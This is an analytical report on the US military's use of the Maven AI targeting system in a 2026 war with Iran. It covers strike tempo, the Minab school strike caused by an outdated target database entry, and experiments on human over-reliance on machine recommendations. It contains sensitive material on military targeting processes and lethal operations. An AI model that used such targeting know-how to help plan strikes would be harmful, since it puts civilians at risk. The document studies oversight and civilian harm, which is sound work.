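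US-led forces also struck targets at a high rate long before Maven. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders made 30,542 requests for targets to be hit, and aircraft hit 19,898 of them, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2003). Dudney's *The Gulf War II Air Campaign, by the Numbers* (2003) says the official report on that air campaign covers 31 days, from 19 March to 18 April. If the target count covers the same period, the average was about 640 a day, nearly twice the US average in Iran.

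The comparison is rough because the two wars differ. In 2003 a ground army was advancing, most of the attacks were on Iraqi troops, and many of the requests were for aircraft to patrol a "kill box", an area where crews looked for targets. Tanks in a desert are easier to find than a hidden missile store. Still, a force without Maven could clearly hit far more than 100 targets a day. The US military's own comparison was also more modest. Airwars reports that the military described the first 24 hours in Iran as roughly "double the scale" of the firepower used on the first day in 2003.

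Airwars estimates that the US and Israel together hit at least 1,000 targets a day in the first four days of the Iran campaign, about twice the rate at the start of the Gaza war. It finds that this opening outpaced any other recent US or Israeli campaign, though its main comparison excludes the 2003 Iraq war because that war involved ground troops. It also says that air forces rarely declared more than 250 targets in a day before October 2023. These figures fit the idea that AI has raised the tempo of strikes, but other things also changed between these wars.

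CENTCOM had been using Maven since at least 2024, but it struck targets much more slowly in Yemen in 2025 than in Iran. In Yemen it struck just over 1,000 Houthi targets in 52 days, or about 20 a day. In Iran it struck as many in one day. Maven may have improved in between, but a better explanation is that the war in Iran was much larger, with more forces and a longer list of targets.

CENTCOM had kept that list for decades, according to Mark Cancian, a retired Marine colonel at CSIS quoted by KEYT. Staff could choose weapons and plan routes for many of the first day's targets long before the order to attack. Israel's 2024 campaign in Lebanon began in a similar way, with 1,600 targets on the first day and only 280 on a day later that week. A force working through targets it had already prepared would likely hit many on the first day and far fewer soon after.

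The supply of weapons also limited the pace of strikes. The US-led coalition used about 5,197 munitions in the first 96 hours, and replacing them would cost $10 billion to $16 billion, according to FPRI's *Over 5000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026). CSIS thinks the pace dropped after the first day because CENTCOM was saving long-range missiles that cost about $3.5 million each. It rose again between the seventh and tenth days, once Iran's air defences were weak enough for aircraft to fly closer and drop guided bombs costing less than $100,000 each. After that, crews needed rest and aircraft needed maintenance.

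CSIS adds that the original target list was probably running out, and that new targets take time to identify, validate and turn into an attack plan. If Maven could deliver 5,000 ready-to-strike targets a day, the military should not have run short, unless Iran had few targets left worth striking.

Israel struck more than 750 targets in the first 24 hours, by CSIS's count, and more than half of the 15,000 that the two countries had struck by the fourteenth day. CENTCOM's totals exclude Israeli strikes, but Israeli attacks on air defences and missile launchers still made the US campaign easier, and would have done so whatever software US forces used.

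The strongest case for the software is probably in dynamic targeting. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that 4,000 of the 13,000 targets were dynamic, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Epic Fury Quelled for Now, Objectives Accomplished, U.S. Forces Remain Ready* (2026). That is about 105 a day, and crews could not have planned those attacks before take-off. Software that finds a launcher in live video and shows which aircraft can reach it would save time on the attacks that allow the least time for planning. Measuring the gain, though, would require a count of dynamic targets from a similar campaign without Maven.

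No one can cleanly separate the effect of the software from that of the old target list, either. Staff may have used Maven before the war to update old entries and add new ones, as the Post's sources suggest. The software may therefore have contributed to the prepared list, but probably not enough to explain a tenfold increase in strikes.

### What the tempo bought

Destroying missile launchers early has a clear military advantage, because a launcher destroyed on the second day of a war has 18 fewer days to do damage than one destroyed on the twentieth. Iranian missile and drone launches fell steeply in the first 100 hours and were down by more than 90 per cent by 25 March, according to CENTCOM figures in *How the First 100 Hours of Operation Epic Fury Shaped the Ceasefire* (Heinrichs, 2026). CSIS suggests that the loss of Iranian commanders may have contributed to the decline, and that Iran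 may also have been saving its remaining weapons.

By early April, US officials were calling the war a complete success. Caine said US forces had destroyed about 80 per cent of Iran's air defences and sunk 150 ships, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said the military had "achieved every single objective". On 7 April, Iran agreed to a ceasefire and to let ships through the Strait of Hormuz, the route for much of the Gulf's oil. If the war had ended there, it would have been good evidence for the value of tempo.

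The fighting resumed, and the two sides reached another ceasefire in June, which President Trump declared over in July, as Holland and Alashray (2026) reported in *Trump says US, Iran agree to continue talks but ceasefire over*. By August two major diplomatic efforts had produced only temporary pauses, according to Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026). In mid-November the United States was blockading Iran by sea and the talks were frozen, according to Outlook India's *Iran War Stalemate* (2026).

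The joint US-Israeli attacks on the first day killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, but his son took over and the government survived. O'Connor (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that in late November Iran was still attacking US forces in the region and the few oil tankers that used the strait. Cooper had reportedly told Washington in July that the list of targets was mostly exhausted, but the United States had not obtained the settlement it wanted.

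### Speed and victory

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". He argued that armed forces mainly use these systems to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that the systems do not address whether striking more targets brings strategic success. Joshi made a similar criticism in March, saying he saw "operational excellence" but no causal link between the targets and the war's aims.

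The strait shows how that link can fail. Suppose Iran has 100 launchers that can hit tankers, and US forces destroy 95 of them. A chart of targets would show 95 per cent success, but if shipowners refuse to sail while any launchers remain, the strait stays closed. Reopening it would then depend on destroying the last five, which are probably the hardest to find.

Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, blames the US Air Force's "obsession" with tempo and sees the war as another failure of strategic air power. The United States had run short of targets without winning long before it had Maven, which weakens the idea in Newsweek's headline that AI betrayed the war effort. O'Connor himself compares Cooper's exhausted target list to remarks by US leaders during the wars in Korea and Afghanistan.

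Former officials told O'Connor that the software largely did what its makers had programmed it to do. Maven's job was to help find and strike targets, while political leaders had the separate task of deciding what would make Iran accept terms. This is a fair defence, and Feldstein could accept most of it, since his complaint is about the leaders.

But the two tasks affect each other. Kraus warns that more efficient targeting could lead decision-makers to order more strikes. A president can see the number of targets struck go up every day, while progress towards a settlement is much harder to measure. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson and once worked at the Pentagon, compared this to earlier wars in which the Pentagon treated body counts as a sign that it was winning. Manson replied that people have to decide what they want AI to do. A government could use it to study an enemy's will to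 fight as well as to find launchers, though its conclusions about will to fight would be much harder to check.

Striking targets quickly was not enough to win the war. The stalemate does not prove that a slower campaign would have gone better, since Iran might then have kept more launchers and killed more people with them.

This counts against the broad claim for hyperwar, that the faster side wins because its opponent can no longer respond. John Allen predicted in 2021 that such an opponent would suffer a "moral collapse". The United States and Israel had nearly ideal conditions for causing one, including surprise, control of the air and the death of Iran's leader on the first day. Yet Iran could still refuse the terms and fire at a tanker from time to time, neither of which required a fast OODA loop. It could wait weeks between attacks and still keep most ships away.

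The evidence better supports a narrower version of the promise, since speed probably helped US and Israeli forces destroy launchers before they could fire. Those strikes resemble the missile fights that Allen and Amir Husain used to illustrate their idea. But Allen and Husain imagined two automated forces. In this war, US officers still made the final decisions, by Cooper's account, and the Iranians had nothing comparable to Maven. The war is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if both sides fought at machine speed.

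## Why did the United States strike a school in Minab?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran war, US missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab and killed about 157 people, most of them children. The US most likely struck the school because its main target database still listed the building as part of a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. A wall had separated the school from the base for about ten years, and a US analyst had noticed the change, but nobody corrected the database. The Maven Smart System then reportedly recommended the site as a target.

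The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so most of the detail comes from unnamed officials who spoke to reporters, particularly for two Bloomberg investigations in June and September 2026.

### The attack and the death toll

Boys studied on the school's ground floor and girls upstairs, though many reports call it a girls' school. Staff had learned that morning that war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. Fooziyeh Zakeri, a teacher who survived, said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11:16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later. In accounts that Airwars (2026) collected from Iranian media, many parents said the strike came 30 minutes or less after they heard the school was closing.

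The missiles were almost certainly American. The New York Times (2026) verified a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base beside the school that day, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks. A Reuters analysis of satellite images, cited in The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*, found at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres. That pattern suggests a planned attack on the whole compound rather than one stray missile. President Trump blamed Iran in March, but Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads CENTCOM, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. The United States has not formally accepted responsibility.

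Early death tolls varied widely, partly because rescuers could not at first identify about 40 per cent of the bodies. The later UN figures come from EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

| Deaths | Who gave the figure | When in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least 175 | Iranian officials, cited by The New York Times | March |
| 168 | Iranian state media | March |
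| 156 | The prosecutor of Minab County, after DNA tests | April |
| At least 168 | A UN communication, citing information it had received | July |
| 157 | A UN fact-finding mission | September |
| At least 157 | Airwars, from a list of names | October |

The prosecutor's total consisted of 73 boys, 47 girls, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. He lowered Iran's own figure, so he probably was not trying to inflate the toll. Airwars and the UN mission each counted 157 dead, including 123 children. This close match may not be independent confirmation, because both may have used some of the same Iranian records.

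The UN mission found "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed a war crime by directing an attack at a civilian building. The mission is not a court, and reasonable grounds are a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. According to Stewart and Zengerle (2026), Cooper told Congress in May that the school stood on an active cruise missile base. But a lawyer quoted by TribLive points out that a school does not lose its civilian status by being close to a military target.

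### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building originally belonged to the naval base, and anyone with satellite images can check when the two were separated. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that the New York Times found a barrier went up between the building and the base between 2013 and 2016, and that Amnesty International reached the same dates. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) narrows this to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The watchtowers near the building disappeared and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink. A play area is visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had a website, and online maps labelled it as a school.

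The only evidence for the next step is what anonymous sources told reporters. According to *Обо всем знали* (2026), InoSMI's Russian translation of Katrina Manson's June article for Bloomberg, an analyst studying possible targets in Iran noticed in 2019 that the site had become a school and wrote a note in a digital intelligence tool. The tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. A single source gave Manson the year. The New York Times had already reported that an analyst noticed the school and told one other person, which fits this account but does not confirm the part about the tool.

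Manson's sources said that staff reviewed the site several times in later years without correcting the entry. The official database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s, and people update it largely by hand. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. When relations with North Korea worsened in 2017, intelligence agencies needed more than a year to update critical information on several thousand targets there. Iran's navy was a low priority for the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which runs the database and had concentrated on China, North Korea and Iran's missiles.

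People briefed on the early findings told The New York Times that the DIA had given CENTCOM the site with a code marking it as a military target, and that CENTCOM officers then used the outdated data to create the coordinates. Two US officials gave a similar account in *Pentagon Report* (Turse, 2026), and one of them called the strike a "targeting error". These accounts appeared within two weeks of the attack, when investigators still did not know whether the DIA had newer information.

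Targeting staff also reportedly relied on seven-year-old images. US rules normally require images no more than 90 days old for an estimate of civilian harm. Even images from 2019 should have shown the wall, the entrances and the play area. If the seven-year figure is right, someone could have found the mistake by looking carefully at the old images without assuming that the label was correct.

Staff had another chance to catch the error while preparing for war. Analysts had been repeatedly warned to recheck old intelligence but could not update everything before the strikes, according to CNN reporting described in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. One source said of the Minab entry, "It was obviously old info." In the weeks before the attack, the military added hundreds of locations to its lists of potential targets, which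 left more to review, according to a Washington Post story cited in Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?*.

CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the operation. It could also have asked intelligence agencies to recheck the evidence, a step called target vetting. One former senior official considered it unthinkable that a commander would skip vetting on the first day of a campaign, but it is unclear whether CENTCOM asked for it.

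According to Bloomberg's September investigation, as summarised by EconoTimes, Maven recommended the site as a target for the first day. Bloomberg's sources had taken part in the internal review but spoke anonymously. It is not publicly known who approved the target or what evidence that person saw. According to the UN mission, two cruise missiles then hit the school.

### Would it have happened without AI?

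In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, which was probably an ordinary human error in wartime. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* makes the same case, reporting that the site came from a decades-old target list.

The timing supports them, because the building got its military label before Maven existed, and staff working from paper could have copied the same label. The bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 was a very similar mistake. George Tenet, then the director of the CIA, told Congress that year that database maintenance had "suffered" because the agency's workforce was "spread thin".

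Bad data explains why the building was on the list, but not why nobody removed it. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on targeting and civilian harm, told Turse that outdated imagery was common in operations and that the first intelligence on a target "is just the start". Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told Bloomberg that a command has no excuse for failing to check its intelligence. He also said that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people for the jobs.

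Too much trust in AI could explain some of the missed checks. Bloomberg's September sources said that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, and that the software had cut the time needed to prepare target lists from hours to minutes. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) reports that officials familiar with the inquiry named heavy reliance on AI and compressed timelines among the failures.

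An officer who sees a site on a list that software produced that morning may assume that the evidence is equally recent, even if the entry is old.

Preparing target lists faster can also increase the backlog of targets waiting to be rechecked. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team can thoroughly recheck 50 targets a day, so a list of 1,000 takes 20 days. If software cuts the time needed to prepare the list from five hours to five minutes, the rechecking still takes 20 days. If the software also makes it easy to add 300 more targets, the rechecking takes 26 days.

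However, there is little public evidence of how this happened at Minab. Bloomberg's sources judged that staff were overconfident, but nobody has published how long the staff spent on this site or whether they would have spent longer without Maven. The attack also used deliberate targeting, so the pressure probably came from the size of the list and the date of the war, not from a target that was about to escape.

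Some critics cited Maven's record at recognising objects. Air Force Times reports that, in Pentagon data from 2024, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. Recognition errors probably had little to do with the Minab strike, where the mistake was about who used the building.

The March and September accounts differ less than they seem to. Officials in March explained where the error came from, while the sources in September described how Maven passed it on and how people trusted the result. Klare, writing between the two, considered AI's role unclear, though he also wrote that the school had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision.

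Critics of Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth blame the strike on cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Turse reports that Hegseth had spent the year before the strike cutting programmes meant to reduce civilian casualties. Bloomberg found that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the Minab site before the attack, and linked this to staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role. A former official told TribLive that work to update the no-strike list had stopped. CENTCOM denied a claim that it had only one person left working on civilian protection.

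Staff had failed to correct the entry for years before Hegseth took office, so the cuts cannot explain the original mistake. But the specialists might have caught it, because their job is to look for civilians near a target. They could have found the school in minutes on an online map, which did not depend on the target database. With about 1,000 targets on the first day, though, even a full team might not have had time to examine this one.

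All three explanations could be true. The old database entry made the school a target, trust in Maven may have discouraged staff from rechecking the entry, and the cuts left fewer people to do so. The evidence is strongest for the data failure, because satellite images confirm that the site had changed and several news organisations reported the outdated entry. The strike might still have happened without Maven, but a corrected database would very probably have prevented it.

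CENTCOM and DIA officials also have reason to blame each other, since the strike could be explained by the DIA supplying bad data or by CENTCOM failing to check it. Egypt Independent (2026) describes friction between the two over the inquiry. The full report could help by showing who opened the file, when, and what they saw.

### Did a person make the final decision?

David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, told a conference organised by the Indian broadcaster NDTV in October that he believed a person had made the final decision to strike the school, although AI had helped with the targeting. He is probably right, but this was his own assessment, and the Pentagon had not published findings that could confirm it.

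His statement also settles little, because Bloomberg never reported that the software ordered the attack. A person is supposed to approve every strike that uses Maven, so the dispute is about what that person knew.

An officer who saw only a label identifying the site as an IRGC facility, valid coordinates and Maven's recommendation could have approved the target in good faith without knowing a school was there. Human approval therefore doesn't rule out bad data, too much trust in AI or a missing civilian-harm review as causes of the strike.

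Commanders cannot blame the software for a decision they made themselves. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows the United States failed to take all feasible precautions, whichever program delivered the intelligence.

### More AI to check the intelligence

CENTCOM responded by giving AI a larger role in checking targets. It worked with the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir to make dozens of changes to the Maven system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. CENTCOM also added more publicly available information and tightened the procedures for reviewing targets before a strike.

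These changes address the right problem. The database and the online maps contradicted each other about the Minab building, and software can quickly check thousands of database entries against maps. Semafor's report also suggests that AI might have caught the mistake.

In an invented example, 20 of 1,000 old entries are wrong, and software flags 18 of them along with 98 of the 980 correct ones. Analysts can then examine 116 entries instead of 1,000 and have a good chance of finding most of the mistakes. But the software misses two wrong entries, and officers may trust those more than before because it found no problem with them.

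Someone also has to act on each warning, because Maven cannot correct the official database itself. An analyst could see a warning that a building is a school while the database still lists it as a military site. Something similar reportedly happened in 2019, when the analyst's note was in one system and the official entry was in another. Some defence officials and outside experts still worry that old or incorrect intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake.

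Oliverio reports that critics at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026 doubted that human approval is enough and warned that AI targeting may move faster than people can verify it. The Minab strike supports the doubt about approval more clearly than the warning about speed. If Bloomberg's account is right, the military had almost seven years to act on the analyst's note. More time before the strike would have helped only if someone had used it to question the old label.

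### The unpublished inquiry

A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. On 10 March, the White House said the Pentagon would publish a full report (Amnesty International USA, 2026). By 11 March, the Pentagon had opened a formal investigation into how the mistake happened, not whether the United States was responsible (Lonsdorf, 2026).

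Cooper appointed an Air Force general from outside CENTCOM to lead the investigation. The general submitted a first version in April, but CENTCOM kept it under review. Cooper told Congress in May that the inquiry was "complex" and nearly finished. The Senate Armed Services Committee later approved a bill that would limit Hegseth's travel funds until he released the findings.

In a letter on 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Hegseth to set a publication date by 26 October. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections to release the report. The Pentagon does not appear to have released it since the elections in November.

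## Do people rely too much on a machine's recommendation?

People sometimes follow a machine's advice when they should not, but in several military experiments they ignored it or preferred advice from humans. Over-reliance seems worst when people cannot easily check the advice and the machine has usually been right. Both conditions are common in real targeting, so it is plausible that some CENTCOM staff trusted Maven too much before the Minab strike, as Bloomberg's sources said. However, no experiment has reproduced the pressures of war.

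### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias means relying on a machine's output more than its accuracy warrants. The standard definition, quoted in *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper about hiring software, covers errors of commission and errors of omission. An officer makes an error of commission by following a wrong recommendation, such as approving a strike on a warehouse because the software labels it a rocket store when families are living there. An error of omission is missing a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when an officer never asks about a nearby school.

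Errors of omission are harder to notice because the screen shows nothing to disagree with. War on the Rocks (2026) describes a related problem, in which software rules out options before the commander knows they exist. If the software leaves a safer target off the list, an officer can weigh every listed option perfectly and never consider the safer one. War on the Rocks does not call this automation bias, because the commander is not misjudging any visible option.

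*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* distinguishes two degrees of over-reliance on a machine. Some people don't look at contrary evidence within easy reach, while others know about it but follow the machine anyway. Requiring officers to open the latest photographs would help those who had not looked, but it would do little for an officer who saw children's clothes drying outside a warehouse and still accepted the machine's label.

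Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's output when following it would have been right. Automation bias leads to mistakes only when the machine is wrong, so less of one does not have to mean more of the other.

Suppose software makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 wrong, and an officer accepts 90 per cent of both kinds. The officer approves 18 wrong targets and rejects eight right ones. If training makes the officer more suspicious of everything and the acceptance rate falls to 50 per cent, the officer approves only ten wrong targets but rejects 40 right ones. If the officer instead learns to spot outdated images, he or she might approve only five wrong targets while still rejecting eight right ones. To reject fewer right targets as well, the officer would also have to get better at recognising good recommendations.

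People have been killed both because operators trusted a machine too much and because they trusted it too little. On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected this in favour of their own mistaken judgement. Some of the crew may have misread the system rather than distrusted it, since they reported that the plane was descending while the ship's data showed it climbing. In either case, the system had the better information, so telling the crew to be more sceptical of it would not have saved the airliner.

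Over-reliance on automation contributed to two accidents in 2003, in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people after the Patriot's automated systems misidentified friendly aircraft. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) say in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* that the established practice of defaulting to the automated settings helped cause the accidents.

### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, took part in an experiment that Lauren Kahn, Michael Horowitz and Laura Resnick Samotin published a year later. The cadets used the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail to judge whether aircraft in pictures were friendly or hostile. After five practice rounds with feedback, each cadet did ten more rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds.

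In most rounds the cadets then received advice, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could keep or change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They described the adviser sometimes as extensively tested and sometimes as still in testing.

The comparison group was 702 people aged 25 or younger who had attended university, drawn from an identical 2022 survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. The main results come from the easier rounds with AI advice.

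| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of all these trials | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of trials with wrong advice (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Coded as rejecting correct advice, as a share of all these trials | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The adjusted figures are about twice as high because they leave out the trials in which the advice was right, when nobody could make this mistake. The cadets followed wrong advice 20 times, which is 3.9 per cent of 516 trials but about 8 per cent of the roughly 250 trials in which the advice was wrong. The adjusted figures also account for differences in age, sex, trust in AI, background in AI and skill at the task. By either measure, cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public.

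The figures for rejecting correct advice are less reliable. Kahn and colleagues coded participants as averse if they did not switch to the AI's correct answer. They say they counted only cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but this does not seem to match the totals. The cadets did 2,360 rounds, about 44 per cent of them with AI advice and half of them easy, which gives almost exactly the 516 trials in the table. The count therefore seems to include cadets who agreed with the AI, because they identified the aircraft correctly and kept their answer after the AI confirmed it.

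This affects the comparison because the cadets got 77 per cent of the practice rounds right and the public only 52 per cent. More of the cadets' unchanged answers were probably cases where they already agreed with the machine, so they may have been less averse to its advice than the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them readier to accept good advice. The invented example of the suspicious officer shows that this is possible, but these figures don't establish it.

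Cadets were nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as well tested, and it made little difference whether it was an AI or a human. The public hardly reacted to either description. Kahn and colleagues see the cadets' response as good judgement. It would be if the description were true, but in the experiment the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Officers who rely on a supplier's test results face the same problem if those results do not apply to the war they are fighting.

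There are several reasons not to assume that officers in combat would do as well as the cadets:

- The cadets were about 23 years old on average, and nobody would die if they made a mistake.
- The public took the survey three years earlier, before chatbots became common. Some of the cadets' advantage may come from growing up with AI, not from military training. Kahn and colleagues doubt this, arguing that the average person's understanding of AI had changed little.
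- The experiment did not test errors of omission, because participants could change an answer only after receiving advice.
- In the easier rounds, participants could check the advice by comparing the aircraft with a guide.

The last of these may matter most. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of this analysis because one feature of the aircraft was hidden and participants could not verify the answer. Those rounds were more like the warehouse, where an officer cannot tell from a photograph of the roof whether there are rockets inside.

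### When people cannot check the advice

Over-reliance was much more common in an experiment that gave people no way to check the machine's advice. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated drone mission with 135 participants. In each round, they saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, marked as showing enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its mark, and they had to recall which it was. A humanlike robot agreed or disagreed with them at random, and they could then change their answer and decide whether to fire a missile.

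When the robot disagreed, people changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time. Their accuracy in these cases fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, so they would have done better to ignore the robot. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. People who changed their minds had initially been less confident. People were also less willing to switch from "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, which suggests they took the choice to kill seriously.

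The 58.3 per cent figure covers only disagreements, whereas the cadets' 8.3 per cent also includes rounds in which the cadet and the AI made the same mistake. Correcting for this would probably raise the cadets' figure only to about 10 per cent. The rest of the gap may come from differences in the participants, the use of a talking robot or the task. The lack of a chance to check is a likely cause, but no experiment has changed that condition alone.

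An Australian experiment had the opposite result when people could see the threat for themselves. In *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues (2026) showed officer cadets video clips of a person approaching a soldier and had them choose whether to shoot. The person might carry a rifle, a pistol, a camera or a phone. Some clips had a correct AI-style label, some had a wrong one and some had no label.

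The labels made no significant difference to the decisions of the first 54 cadets. The researchers suspected that the clips were too clear for anyone to need a label, so they blurred the clips and tested another 27 cadets. The share of correct decisions fell from 77.6 to 69.4 per cent, but the labels still had no significant effect. A test of only 27 people could miss a moderate effect. The result also weakens the case for such labels, because the correct ones did not measurably help.

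The largest military experiment found signs of aversion to algorithms. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), by Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, tested a replica of a real AI targeting system on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) says participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software, especially if many civilians were at risk. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

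Shereshevsky argues that legal scholars often assume automation bias without testing for it, but warns that this is only one study, with clear limitations. One limitation is that comparing two sources can show which one people prefer but not whether they trust either the right amount. If participants approved too many weak cases from human analysts, they could approve somewhat fewer from software and still rely on it too much. Closing the gap between the two is an improvement only if the software deserves as much trust as the analysts.

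The Israeli result is also compatible with the 20-second checks in Gaza, because people who distrust software may still follow a policy that lets them skip the evidence. Kahn and colleagues likewise treat instructions to trust an algorithm too much as a failure by the organisation rather than bias in the person who obeys.

Senior American officers say they are selective about AI too. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) reports an October 2023 survey of officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. They trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, when people kept some control, and when there was international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that soldiers defer to machines uncritically. But the survey asked about attitudes to AI in strategic decisions, so it cannot show what the same officers would do when tired and faced with dozens of targets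 to review.

### Does knowing more about AI help?

A little knowledge of AI may make people rely on it more. In the 2022 survey that supplied the West Point comparison group, Horowitz and Kahn scored roughly 9,000 people on their background in AI, based on a short quiz, how much they had heard about or studied AI, and whether they had programmed or used AI products. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after about 20 per cent of the AI's recommendations. The rate rose to 25 per cent as scores increased, then fell to 16 per cent for the highest scores.

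Horowitz and Kahn attribute the pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it. People with no background in AI tend to be wary of it, while those with a lot know some of the ways it fails. In the raw data, openness to the AI's advice peaked at around the average score, so the most receptive people were fairly typical members of the public.

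The result needs some caution because changing an answer is not always a mistake, and the advice in this survey was right in about half of the cases. The estimate for experts is also uncertain, because only 25 people gave fully correct answers to both quiz questions.

If the pattern is real, a one-hour briefing on AI could turn wary officers into overconfident ones. The cadets had a much stronger background in AI than the public, which might have put them past the peak. However, when Kahn and colleagues analyzed individuals across both groups and accounted for being at West Point, background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Military training, motivation or something else about the cadets may explain their result better.

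### Reliable machines and rare errors

More accurate software can make people worse at catching its mistakes. Lyell and Coiera's 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with machines that were consistently very accurate than with machines whose accuracy varied. This is probably because checking comes to seem pointless. An officer who has checked the original images for 200 targets and found nothing wrong will probably look less carefully at the next one.

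Suppose, with invented numbers, that software makes 1,000 recommendations.

| | Older software | Better software | Better software, less alert officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| Share that officers catch | 80% | 80% | 25% |
| Wrong targets approved | 20 | 4 | 15 |

A planner who tested the officers with the old software would expect the new software to cut wrong approvals from 20 to four. If the officers relax and catch only 25 per cent of the new software's 20 mistakes, they would approve 15 wrong targets. That is still an improvement, but if the new software made 40 mistakes and the officers caught the same percentage, they would approve 30 wrong targets, more than with the old software.

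Wrong advice can greatly reduce even experts' accuracy. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists classified 82.3 per cent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent.

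Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. All of the radiologists saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from that early reliability. The system's errors were also common, at 30 per cent of the later cases.

Workload and tiredness make mistakes harder to catch. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to notice errors when a system has generally been reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is nearly over. These conditions could easily arise in a targeting cell late on the first day of a campaign. *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* describes an experiment on detecting undersea threats in which tired people became more confident in their false alarms.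 Software that pointed out possible targets did not improve participants' performance at the times of day when they were most alert, but it seemed to stop their detection from getting worse with tiredness.

A rare mistake may also look like every other case. When a program processes something unlike its training data, it may give a wrong answer and report its usual level of confidence. An outdated database entry, as at Minab, may look the same as a correct one. To catch such mistakes, an officer also has to check cases that don't look suspicious.

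### Which remedies work?

The best-supported remedy is to get people to check the advice against other evidence, but researchers have had trouble doing this. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) reviewed research from fields such as medicine, law and public administration, and found that people who put more effort into checking were less complacent about bad recommendations. But *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* concludes that the remedies researchers had tested, including those aimed at checking, had "produced little success".

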